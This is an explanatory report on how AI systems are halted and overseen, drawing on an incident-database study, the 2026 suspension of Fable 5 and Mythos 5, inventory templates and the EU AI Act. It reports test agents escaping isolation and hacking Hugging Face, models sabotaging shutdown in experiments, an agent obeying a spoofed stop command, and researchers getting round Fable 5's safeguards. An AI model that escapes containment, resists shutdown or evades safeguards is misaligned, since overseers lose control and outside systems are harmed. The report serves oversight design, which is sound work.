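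The six stopping points are not a complete list. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to exchange messages and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Perez notes that the agents communicated through a shared store of software components, which was another place to stop them. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI traced them to its own test four days later. Hugging Face had no authority over the agents and no access to their servers, so it could only defend its own systems, which was enough to end the attack.

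Perez argues that the mechanism for stopping an agent must be outside the agent. One reason is that in experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs so that they could finish a task. Moving the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, made most models more likely to resist. These situations were artificial, and Perez found only two cases of resistance among more than a thousand real incidents. Agents can also obey a stop command from the wrong person. In another study, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's. Something other than the agent should therefore check who is giving a stop command.

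Stopping a system can also cause a disaster even when people follow the instructions. In July 2013 a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down as railway instructions directed, not knowing that this would make the train unsafe. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. An AI agent may also be keeping something safe while it runs. If the hotel's agent also adjusts the temperature of a cold store, for instance, switching it off to stop the linen orders could spoil the food.

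### How often does anybody stop a harmful system?

Perez searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI, for cases where an AI system was actually halted. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents from 2003 onwards. Perez used 80 of them to develop questions, which two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then answered for the other 1,400, each without access to the other's answers.

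The models first classified each incident by whether AI was central or incidental to the harm. Excluding the 187 incidental cases left 1,213. For each of these, the models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether stopping it had been feasible. Perez resolved disagreements using a written procedure and personally decided those involving agents or physical harm.

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, something did:

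| What stopped the system | Incidents | Example or description |
|---|---|---|
| Private withdrawal | 76 | Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day, after it produced racist posts (2016) |
| Agency order | 58 | The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes (2019) |
| Court order | 41 | A Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro (2022) |
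| Infrastructure cut-off | 34 | A platform or cloud company cuts the system off |
| Built-in technical stop | 32 | A cut-off inside the system acts as the event unfolds |

Perez also examined what had been missing in the 972 incidents without a stop. A stop was possible in principle in all of them. In 340, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, no stop existed at the time. Of these, 506 had the necessary technology but lacked the legal or institutional authority to carry out or compel a stop, and 126 lacked the technology. COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for American courts, is an example of missing authority. Its critics documented errors and racial skew and challenged it in court, but neither the judges who heard the challenges nor anyone else halted it. The technology was missing in a fatal 2016 crash, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to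 distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. No system then existed that could have recognised the danger and stopped the car in time.

For agents the pattern was reversed, with 5 incidents lacking authority and 30 lacking technology. This finding doesn't apply directly to office software, because 15 of those 30 incidents involved vehicles, 8 involved robots, and only 6 involved software agents. Perez's sample contains 120 incidents with agents. Something stopped the system in 38 of them, and a stop was absent in 35. The figures imply that in the other 47 a stop was available and nobody used it, which makes an unused stop more common than a missing one.

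The two models agreed in 91 percent of incidents on whether AI was central, in 80 percent on what had stopped the system, and in only 60 percent on whether a stop had been feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For these three questions it was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32, although kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they did here. The count of 972 is therefore more reliable than the division into 340 and 632. There is no agreement rate for the split between 506 and 126, because Perez recorded that distinction only in the final, settled coding. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

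One coding convention raises the figure of 506. Perez counted deepfakes and other AI-made content that spreads through platforms as lacking authority, reasoning that the main things missing were a legal duty to act and a remedy that works across borders. Yet according to the coding instructions, no technology can reliably screen such content in advance. Anyone who considers that the main obstacle would move many of these incidents to the other column. The effect could be large, since 236 of the 506 are informational harms, the category that includes many deepfakes.

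"Lacking authority" is also hard to apply because a company can nearly always withdraw its own product. Microsoft, for example, needed no law to take Tay offline. A stricter coder might say of many of the 506 that the owner could have stopped the system but chose not to. Perez concedes that this boundary is hard to draw in some cases. It is also unclear what counts as a "stop". Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018 counts, although the pedestrian its car had struck was already dead. A Californian shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one hitting a child does not count, because the harm was over.

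The largest problem is selection, because the database collects things that went wrong. If an engineer halts a faulty pricing tool within a minute and nobody is harmed, no newspaper reports it and it probably never enters the database. So the study does not show that 80 percent of faulty AI systems run unchecked. The same bias probably makes built-in stops look rarer than they are, since a cut-off that works in time prevents the harm that would have made the news. The study does support the narrower conclusion that when somebody halted an AI system after reported harm, the decision usually came from a company, an agency or a court, and somebody had to be in a position to make it.

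### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the best-documented halt of 2026, the right to stop a system was separate from the means to do so. On 9 June the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations working on cyber-defence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with potentially harmful hacking tasks.

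Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon told US officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June that its researchers had found a way round the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the warning came from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and that fears of unauthorised Chinese access also played a part.

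Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model and failed. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Either way, Fable 5 stayed online through the afternoon.

Anthropic received a letter containing an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Governments normally use such directives to keep foreigners from obtaining sensitive technology. This one required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

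Even the source of the order is slightly unclear. Axios wrote that the White House sent the letter, while Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department. The government has not published the order or, as Perez notes, stated its legal basis.

The directive did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by suspending both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Such controls would have let American users keep access in June, but everyone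 would have been asked for proof of citizenship.

Users lost access a little over four and a half hours after the letter and about a day after Amazon's warning. The halt time was longer because it is measured from the start of the fault. If the fault was the weakness in the safeguards, and was present from the release on 9 June, the halt time was more than three days.

Anthropic and the government agreed that someone had got round a safeguard, but disagreed about whether this justified a halt. Amazon's researchers had induced Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and reported that many weaker ones could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, who had seen the report, told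 Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. A person familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Officials also claimed that the company had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

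Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding the bypass trivial, and it had shared the report with Moussouris. The government disclosed no specific finding that others could examine. Perez thinks the dispute was mainly about standing, since the parties disagreed about who should make the final decision on the model's safety. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

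Service came back in stages. On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June after a review. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

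By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, so customers got back a slightly different service. Perez compares such a return with aviation practice. After the 737 MAX grounding, the US regulator published the corrections that every aircraft needed before it could fly again. Fable 5's customers had no published directive for judging what would end the suspension or when.

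Those customers had no authority over the halt and could not reverse it. On the night of 12 June, a company whose own agent relied on Fable 5 would still have had its program running, but without a working model unless it had arranged a substitute. When customers regained access also depended on where they had bought it. Anthropic restored Fable 5 first on its own platforms and promised only that Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services would follow "as quickly as possible".

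## What should an inventory entry say about oversight and stopping?

With a good inventory, Fable 5's business customers could have looked up, within minutes of its suspension, which of their systems used the model and what would replace it. Several published schemes record which systems use a model but not what would replace it. HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies information security, requires organisations that it assesses on AI security to list each AI system's platform, models (with name and version), owner, risk category and outside suppliers. HITRUST files the requirement under asset management, and the list suits that purpose, because a security team that learns of a flaw in a model can find every system containing it. But the list has no field for human oversight or for how to switch a system off.

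The omission is odder in Australia, where the National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) includes "Maintain human control" among its six essential practices. The government's companion *AI register template* (2026) has twelve recommended fields, none of which concerns oversight or stopping. The template is meant to be used alongside impact assessments and risk management, so an organisation may well describe its oversight there, but in an emergency someone would first have to find the right document.

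Other schemes go further. In its self-assessment *Using an AI system in production* (2022), the French data protection authority, CNIL, asks whether an operator can change a single decision or stop the system, and gives the example of cutting off a chatbot whose behaviour has drifted. IF4IT's *AI Agents Inventory and Attributes*, a schema from a US foundation for information technology, has a "Stop Authority" field for the person or role entitled to halt an agent and a "Kill Switch" field for the mechanism.

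The closest official model covers trading algorithms, whether or not they use AI. Britain's bank regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2018), expects firms to have manual and automatic controls that stop trading, and to document how those controls work.

| Fact | HITRUST | CNIL | PRA | IF4IT (ownership and operational fields) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the system | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
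| Oversight model | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who may order a halt | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Means of halting | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Treatment of unfinished work | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Speed of the halt | No | No | Yes | No |
| Who may restart | No | No | Yes | No |
| Testing of the halt | No | Yes | Yes | No |

CNIL and the PRA are rated "partly" on the right to order a halt because neither asks for it directly. CNIL asks whether the people responsible for supervision are clearly identified, and the PRA expects the kill switch to have an owner and a process governing its use.

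### Model, system, use case or agent

An organisation has to decide what each inventory entry describes before anyone fills it in. For example, a bank might use one language model both to summarise staff meetings and to draft loan assessments. If the inventory lists models, both uses share a single entry, which makes a faulty version easy to trace. But that entry cannot accurately record one form of oversight, because nobody checks the meeting summaries and a loan officer reviews every assessment.

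When one model assesses loans and summarizes meetings, an inventory of use cases has an entry for each use and can describe its supervision, but doesn't show that the two uses share a model. If an engineer halts the model because of a bad loan assessment, the meeting summaries stop too, which a reader of either entry would not expect. An inventory of systems is better for recording how to halt AI, since engineers switch off programs and servers, though one system may serve several departments with different supervisors. Separate entries for agents can show each agent's tools and permissions. They are less useful for recording what passes between agents, such as a task that a halted agent has already handed to another.

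Singapore's banks show why the use case matters. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), a paper from the country's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, reports that inventories help banks keep AI within its approved scope. Approval in one country should not count automatically in another, where the data and assumptions may differ. One bank built a use-case inventory that drew on its model inventory and its data, technology and operations records, so that staff could see how these records were linked.

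MAS has not required this choice. Its draft guidelines called for an inventory of "AI use cases, systems or models", according to Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*. MAS issued the final version on 7 October 2026, according to Tan (2026), *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. It takes effect in October 2027, with some sections following a year later, and MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents.

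The most workable arrangement is probably to give each use case its own entry, linked to a record of the system that runs it. The use-case entry describes the supervision, and the system record lists the stop points and every other use that stopping the system would interrupt. Firms then have two records to maintain, but a small firm with one use per system can merge them.

### A constructed example

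In this invented entry, a retailer's AI agent handles refunds for online orders. It pays refunds of up to €200 on its own, but needs a clerk's approval for larger ones.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit of record | Refunds for online orders, handled by the refund agent; an outside provider supplies the model |
| Decision types and oversight model | Refund up to €200: on the loop. Refund above €200: in the loop. Refusal of any amount: on the loop |
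| Overseer | Refunds supervisor on shift for the on-the-loop decisions; refunds clerk for approvals |
| Training | One day on the agent's known faults and the halt procedure, repeated yearly |
| Hours of cover | 08:00 to 22:00 daily; at other times the agent queues requests and pays nothing |
| May order a halt | Head of customer service; deputy: duty operations manager |
| Can carry out a halt | Payments engineer on call; deputy: second engineer on the rota |
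| Triggers | Unusual refunds, or complaints that suggest a fault |
| Stop points | First, the agent's access to the payment system; second, the server that runs its program |
| Safe state | No new payments; every request marked paid or unpaid; payments already sent listed for checking |
| Fallback service | Clerks process refunds by hand, up to 60 an hour |
| Halt time | 25 minutes |
| May authorise restart | Head of customer service and payments engineer together, after a test on 100 past requests |
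| Last tested | 14 October 2026, on a weekday afternoon |
| Changes that force a review | New model version or tool; change to the €200 limit, the hours or a role; any incident |

No single employee could complete this form, because the head of customer service knows the supervisor's hours, but only an engineer knows what happens to a payment when someone withdraws the agent's access. Gaube and colleagues likewise found that completing their oversight template properly required people who know the task, people who know the technology, and people who know AI governance and ethics.

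### What each field has to settle

The field for decision types is easy to leave incomplete. A manager describing this agent would mention small and large refunds but might well forget refusals, which the agent also makes on its own and which customers are most likely to dispute. The choice of labels also matters. IF4IT's sample values, such as "per-output approval" and "autonomous with exception review", are harder to misread than "on the loop", for which CNIL's list repeats the loose European definition.

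At 400 refunds an hour, the supervisor has nine seconds for each, so "on the loop" can only mean watching totals and checking a few cases. The entry should say this. CNIL asks whether supervisors have enough training and information and can easily exercise control. Gaube and colleagues add how often monitoring takes place. The entry should record hours of cover separately, because a company may describe its monitoring as continuous even though the staff who do it leave at six. If the retailer's agent kept paying refunds overnight, a fault at 22:05 could run for almost ten hours.

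An entry can name people or roles, and both have drawbacks. IF4IT wants a single accountable individual for each agent, so that responsibility is not spread across a committee. But names go out of date quickly, and a role alone doesn't tell staff whom to phone. The retailer's entry gives roles and relies on a duty rota for names and numbers, which works as long as somebody maintains the rota. The US standards agency NIST advises organisations to document the roles and responsibilities for overseeing deployed systems.

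The entry should list stop authority and stop capacity on separate lines, with a deputy for each. If two people may order a halt, it should also record that either can act alone. In Gaube and colleagues' air traffic control example, both controllers and supervisors have the authority to disable a malfunctioning system. The paper lists unclear responsibilities between the two as a way for oversight to fail. A halt can also be partial. In the paper's radiology example, the clinical lead suspends the AI only for the affected conditions, then informs the hospital's digital team and the vendor. The retailer could likewise stop refunds for one product line, but only if an engineer has built a way to do it.

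The PRA's inventory of risk controls is a useful pattern for recording triggers. A firm records whether each control only sends an alert or changes what the algorithm does, who receives the alert and when, the control's current setting, and who may alter it. The last item is important because anyone who can raise a threshold can in effect switch the control off. CNIL suggests using a confidence indicator to pick out cases that need a person, though this would miss cases where the system reports high confidence but is wrong.

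An entry should list stop points in the order staff should try them. It should include any outside the organisation, just as the PRA expects firms to list the controls they set at trading venues. If the retailer's bank can block payments from the agent's account, the bank's emergency number is a stop point too.

The safe state describes what happens to unfinished work. The PRA expects trading firms to decide in advance what happens to existing orders when someone uses the kill switch, and refunds raise the same problem. Some tasks cannot pause. Aircraft in flight "cannot be parked", as Gaube and colleagues put it, so controllers can safely switch off a tool that predicts flight paths only if they are ready to manage the traffic without it. The fallback field should therefore state a capacity. The retailer's clerks can process 60 refunds an hour against the agent's 400, so the backlog grows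 by 340 an hour while the agent is stopped. The entry should include this figure even though it may make a manager hesitate to order a halt, because a manager who learns it only after the halt may restart the agent too soon.

Restarting should have a stricter rule than stopping, because a mistaken restart brings the fault back, which is worse than the delay from a mistaken halt. The PRA expects a person, rather than software, to restart trading. Firms must identify who has that authority and set out the factors relevant to the decision. The retailer requires two people and a test on past requests for a restart.

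The last test needs a date and a short description. CNIL asks only whether the organisation has tested the operator's controls "sufficiently", which invites a yes. "14 October 2026, on a weekday afternoon" is more informative, since it shows that nobody has tried a halt on a Saturday night. (Halt drills have their own methods.)

### Where the 25 minutes go

Halt time has four parts: detecting the fault, deciding to stop, reaching the person who can stop the system, and executing the halt. Suppose a software update makes the retailer's agent stop checking whether customers have returned their goods. It keeps paying 400 refunds an hour at an average of €30, or €200 a minute. The supervisor notices complaints from the warehouse after 12 minutes and calls the head of customer service, who takes three minutes to decide. Someone must then reach the on-call engineer, who is at dinner, to execute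 the halt.

| Stage | Minutes | Refunds paid | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 12 | 80 | €2,400 |
| Deciding | 3 | 20 | €600 |
| Reaching the engineer | 8 | 53 | €1,600 |
| Executing | 2 | 13 | €400 |
| Total | 25 | about 167 | €5,000 |

Changing the trigger field would shorten the halt time most. With "unusual refunds" as the trigger, detection depends entirely on the supervisor noticing them. The retailer could instead use an automatic alert after ten refunds without a matching warehouse scan. If every refund during the fault lacks a scan, the tenth comes after a minute and a half, so the halt time falls to 14.5 minutes and the amount paid falls to €2,900. If only one refund in four lacks a scan, the alert takes six minutes, but far less of the money is then going to the wrong people.

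The next line covers stop capacity. If the supervisor had a switch for the agent's payment access and the authority to use it, nobody would need to spend eight minutes finding an engineer. Together with the faster alert, this would cut halt time to 6.5 minutes and the amount to €1,300. A faster kill switch would speed up only the execution itself, saving at most €400. The PRA expects firms to assess the speed of their kill switches, but this also concerns the halt procedure, so a firm could meet the expectation and still take far too long to notice a fault.

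The retailer could go further and let the alert stop the agent automatically. About ten refunds, or €300, would then get through before the agent stopped. But a false alarm would stop it too. If the warehouse scanner broke down for two hours, for example, 680 requests would pile up for the clerks. For €30 refunds, it may be better to have a supervisor decide whether to switch the agent off.

The €5,000 is also the total paid out, which is more than the loss because some customers were owed their money. For a deliberate attack, €5,000 would be an underestimate. Fraudsters who could fool the agent would ask for just under €200 each time, and 167 such refunds come to about €33,000. A cap on total payments in any ten minutes would catch this quickly but would miss the faulty update, under which the totals look normal. IF4IT's schema has a field for rate limits of this kind, and the retailer would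 benefit from adding such a cap.

### Keeping the entry current

An inventory entry can go out of date within a week. HITRUST requires a review of the inventory at least every six months, but its sample tests for assessors refer to an annual review, so an assessor who followed them could pass an inventory that breaks the rule. The PRA expects a review at least once a year, by staff who did not develop the algorithms. Reviewing every six or twelve months is reasonable for a system's purpose, but far too infrequent for the name of the engineer on call.

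Reviews on a fixed schedule therefore need a list of changes that trigger an earlier review. The PRA warns about firms that break a significant change to an algorithm into small ones to avoid rigorous testing. If the retailer reviewed the entry early only when a single increase in the refund limit exceeded 25 percent, three increases of 20 percent would take the limit from €200 to about €346 without a review. Measuring each change against the last reviewed value would trigger a review at the second increase.

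A change in human oversight can affect an AI system's risk rating. MAS found that most banks consider human involvement when they rate a system's risk. However, its list of what their inventories generally record includes owners, sponsors, users, developers and validators, but not overseers. If a bank removes the reviewer whose presence justified a low rating, it might fail to update the rating.

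According to MAS, most banks keep their inventories in dedicated software that can track approvals and issues automatically, while the few that still use spreadsheets are more prone to outdated records. A few banks have made the inventory a checkpoint at different stages of a system's life. The retailer's release process could similarly block a new model version until someone has confirmed the halt procedure, since employees are more likely to keep a record accurate when their own work can't proceed without it.

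Even carefully maintained entries can be inconsistent if the form itself contains errors. In the Australian template, several descriptions are one row out of place, so the description beside "Registered date" is "Risk level assessment result". The examples are in the right rows and most users will work out what each field means, but two departments could still fill in the same field differently.

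### Finding systems that nobody listed

The simplest method is to register systems when they arrive. Under the Australian template, whoever buys or manages a new AI system logs it once the organisation has approved it. This misses AI that arrives without a purchase, such as an automatic reply feature that a supplier adds in an update to a customer-service package. The template calls for the register to include AI features in common software packages, but someone has to notice them first.

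Banks in Singapore also ask staff to attest formally whether they use AI, and a risk-control team may make the final decision on what counts as AI. MAS notes that the definition remains ambiguous because practitioners commonly class some techniques, such as logistic regression, as both AI and ordinary statistics. Staff can attest only to what they recognise, so a sales manager may honestly answer no about a forecasting tool that runs on machine learning. Mondaq's *effective governance of algorithmic trading in wholesale markets* describes a more laborious practice in UK finance, where firms review every part of the business for trading algorithms and then list each system's risk controls, including its kill function.

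For agents, a list of accounts is probably a better starting point than a questionnaire. An agent that issues refunds, for example, needs access to the payment system, so an administrator can list every non-human account with that access and ask who owns it. An account without an owner is worth investigating even if it turns out to have nothing to do with AI.

### What the public version should leave out

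An accurate entry is also useful to an attacker. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight arrangements can become targets. An attacker who read the retailer's full entry would know to claim €199 and, once the new alert was in place, to stop after nine false refunds. They could also call, pretend to be the head of customer service, and order a halt on the busiest day of the year.

The retailer should therefore keep thresholds, contact details, account names and the exact hours of cover internal. It could publish the oversight model for each type of decision, the role that may suspend the agent, the date of the last halt test, and how a customer can reach a clerk. For the full version, a sensible minimum is the PRA's rule for trading inventories, which requires access for all staff responsible for oversight and for the regulator on request. Publishing roles instead of names also protects employees,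 and CNIL cautions that logs kept to explain a system's decisions should not compromise operators' privacy.

Public bodies can justify less secrecy. If a council's software refuses a family housing benefit, the family may need to know the score threshold behind the refusal to contest it, even though that number could help someone cheat. The council can tell the family the threshold without publishing it in a register. It has no comparable reason to conceal whether anyone is entitled to stop the system, and residents should be able to see if that field is blank.

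## What must be written down under the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act does not require the retailer to write such an entry for its refund agent. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, reserves its detailed duties on human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems, which include those that decide who receives a public benefit but not those that handle refunds. The council that scores applications for housing benefit and the company that supplies its software will therefore each have to produce several documents.

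High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The second covers AI that serves as a safety component of products regulated under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 so that the main duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The articles on design, instructions and use are already law, but nobody has to follow them until those dates.

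If the supplier sells the same benefit system to a dozen councils and runs it on its own servers, the supplier is the provider and each council is a deployer.

### What the provider writes

The provider must make oversight possible before it sells the system. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand and monitor it, stay aware of automation bias, and correctly interpret and override its output. They must also be able to intervene in the system or interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

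The Act treats overriding and stopping as separate abilities and gives both to the deployer's overseers. This would help the head of the benefits department, who had the authority to suspend the system but no switch to do it with. A provider might argue that an emergency telephone line to its engineers counts as a "similar procedure", and the text does not clearly rule this out.

Other phrases in the Act are also open to interpretation. Overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and they must be able to intervene "or" interrupt, so a provider could claim that the ability to intervene is enough for its product. Perez points out that the Act also doesn't define a safe state, so somebody has to decide what happens if the benefit system is stopped during a payment run.

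Article 14 sets a number of overseers only for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must each confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities.

The provider describes its oversight measures in two documents. The technical documentation goes to authorities and the bodies that certify products, and Annex IV requires it to include an assessment of the measures the system needs. The instructions for use go to the council, and Article 13 requires them to state those measures. Perez considers both provisions weak on stopping, because the only technical measures they name are ones that help people interpret the output. A provider could write ten pages on how to read a score and one line on how to stop the payments. Neither document needs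 a label such as "in the loop", since Article 14 describes what overseers can do rather than classifying arrangements.

Smaller firms may provide the technical documentation on a simplified form. The 2026 amendments extend this option to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as firms with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Many suppliers of software to local government are probably small enough to qualify.

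### What the deployer has to do and record

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the council to use the system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article does not specify how much authority is necessary. A caseworker who may reverse a refusal has some authority, but not enough to suspend the service. The article also does not require the council to write down who the overseers are, and it expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own staff when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. An inspector could still ask the council to show whom it assigned, which would be hard to do without a written record.

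Under Article 26, the council must keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months, and for longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months would hardly be enough if appeals against a refusal of housing benefit take a year. This system runs on the provider's servers, so the provider may hold the logs instead, and a separate article gives it a similar duty to keep them.

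The council must also monitor the system and suspend its use when it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must then inform the authority and the provider or distributor without undue delay. Read literally, the duty to suspend covers only risks that arise when staff follow the instructions. A council that had been ignoring them would have to start following them, but it wouldn't have to suspend the system under this rule. Banks and insurers meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law, so an auditor may have to look for their records under those rules instead.

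The strictest record-keeping rules apply to police who use AI to identify a suspect in recorded footage. They generally need approval from a judge or an administrative authority and must request it within 48 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop that use immediately and delete the data. They must also document each use in the police file and report on their use every year. The stop rule is unusually clear because it specifies who decides, what triggers the stop and what happens to the data. However, a refusal ends only that search, and the system remains available for others.

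Before first using the benefit system, the council must also assess its impact on fundamental rights. Article 27 places this duty on public bodies, on private firms that provide public services, and on companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. In the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the assessment must describe how the deployer implements the oversight measures and what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint handling.

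The Article 27 assessment comes closer than any other document under the Act to the inventory entry described earlier. Its description of internal governance is the natural place to name the person who may suspend the system, though Article 27 requires neither a name nor a role. The European Union has told its AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act, to develop a questionnaire template for these assessments. If the template included questions about who may order a halt and who can carry it out, deployers across the EU would have to settle both. The amendments also let deployers refer to an existing data protection assessment for matters it covers. This saves work, but someone looking for the stop procedure in an emergency may then need both documents.

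### What the EU database reveals

Article 49, in the text on activeMind.legal, requires public bodies to register themselves and their use of an Annex III system in a public database before they begin using it. The provider registers the system. A council must not use a system that it finds is missing from the database.

The European Commission's *Annex VIII* page lists what each party has to submit, as amended in 2026. The provider gives its contact details, the system's name, purpose and status, a concise description of the system's data and operating logic, its certificates, and the countries where the system is available. The council gives its contact details, a link to the provider's entry, and summaries of its fundamental rights assessment and any data protection assessment.

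The list has no field for the oversight model or for who can halt the system. A resident could learn something about the oversight model from the instructions for use, which providers must upload and which describe the oversight measures. But instructions for a product sold to a dozen councils can't identify who supervises it in a particular council. The council's summary of its rights assessment might identify them, but Annex VIII requires only a summary of the "findings", and a council could reasonably leave out its staffing. The status field has values for systems in service, withdrawn or recalled, but none for a system that a council has temporarily suspended.

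Much of the database is also closed or incomplete by design:

- Law enforcement, migration and border control systems go into a non-public section, and their providers do not upload instructions for use.
- Operators of critical infrastructure such as gas, heating and electricity register nationally, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*.
- Private deployers do not register, so the database will not show which employers use a particular hiring tool.
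- Providers that consider an Annex III system harmless enough to escape the high-risk rules must still register it, but the 2026 amendments deleted the summary of their reasons from the entry.

The database is so far a proof of concept. The European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* calls it the official database. In August 2026, its list of deployments had 22 entries with deployer names such as "TestPTS" and "six-seven", and these entries are evidently test data. The list shows each system's name, deployer, field of use, status and date.

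### No general duty to keep an inventory

The AI Act does not require an organisation to keep an internal inventory of all the AI systems it uses. Its duties apply to individual high-risk systems. A council with thirty AI systems, two of them high-risk, must register its use of those two but need not keep a list of the others.

In practice, an organisation with thirty AI systems, two of them high-risk, can hardly comply without some kind of list. It has to check all thirty to know which are high-risk, and the Act's prohibitions and its duty to support staff's AI literacy also apply beyond high-risk systems. But the list could consist of names and risk classes. An organisation that wants it to show who may halt each system has to add that information itself, even for high-risk systems.

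### Who may halt what

Four parties have the power to halt a high-risk system. If the deployer is private, three of them will usually be private too. For the benefit system, the four parties are as follows.

| Party | What it can or must do | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| The council's overseer | Interrupt the system in operation (Article 14) | The product at the other councils |
| The council as deployer | Suspend its own use when it sees a risk (Article 26) | The product at the other councils |
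| The provider | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules (Article 20) | Systems already in use, if it only withdraws the product from sale |
| The market surveillance authority | Require correction, withdrawal or recall, and act itself if the operator does not (Article 79) | The system, until the authority's deadline passes |

The authority's deadline can be up to 15 working days. Perez observes that no public authority may use the stop button that Article 14 requires. An authority can act against a system in operation only through a "recall", which legally includes taking the system out of service or disabling its use. It can also act against a system that complies with every rule but is still dangerous.

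Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office alone supervises providers whose system runs on a general-purpose model that they or their corporate group developed, with exceptions that include critical infrastructure and AI in regulated products. If the benefit system came from such a company, the AI Office would supervise the provider, and the national authority would supervise the council. A national authority that suspected the provider of a breach would have to ask the AI Office to act, and the office would have up to four months to say whether it will. In the meantime, the council would still have to suspend its own use of the system if it saw a risk.

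The Commission can also require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model itself. Such an order would affect customers much as the suspension of Fable 5 did.

Fines for breaching the main provider and deployer duties go up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, and now for small mid-caps, the limit is the lower figure, so a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million risks at most €3 million. Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of turnover, so a false statement about a stop procedure can itself lead to a fine. Each country decides to what extent it fines public bodies, and the council may face no fine. The list of duties with these EU-wide maximums does not include Article 27, so the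 penalty for skipping a rights assessment depends mainly on national law.

For systems it supervises, the AI Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily income or turnover until the company carries out an ordered correction. These payments put pressure on a provider that refuses a recall, but they work over days rather than minutes.

### Notifications without a coordinated stop

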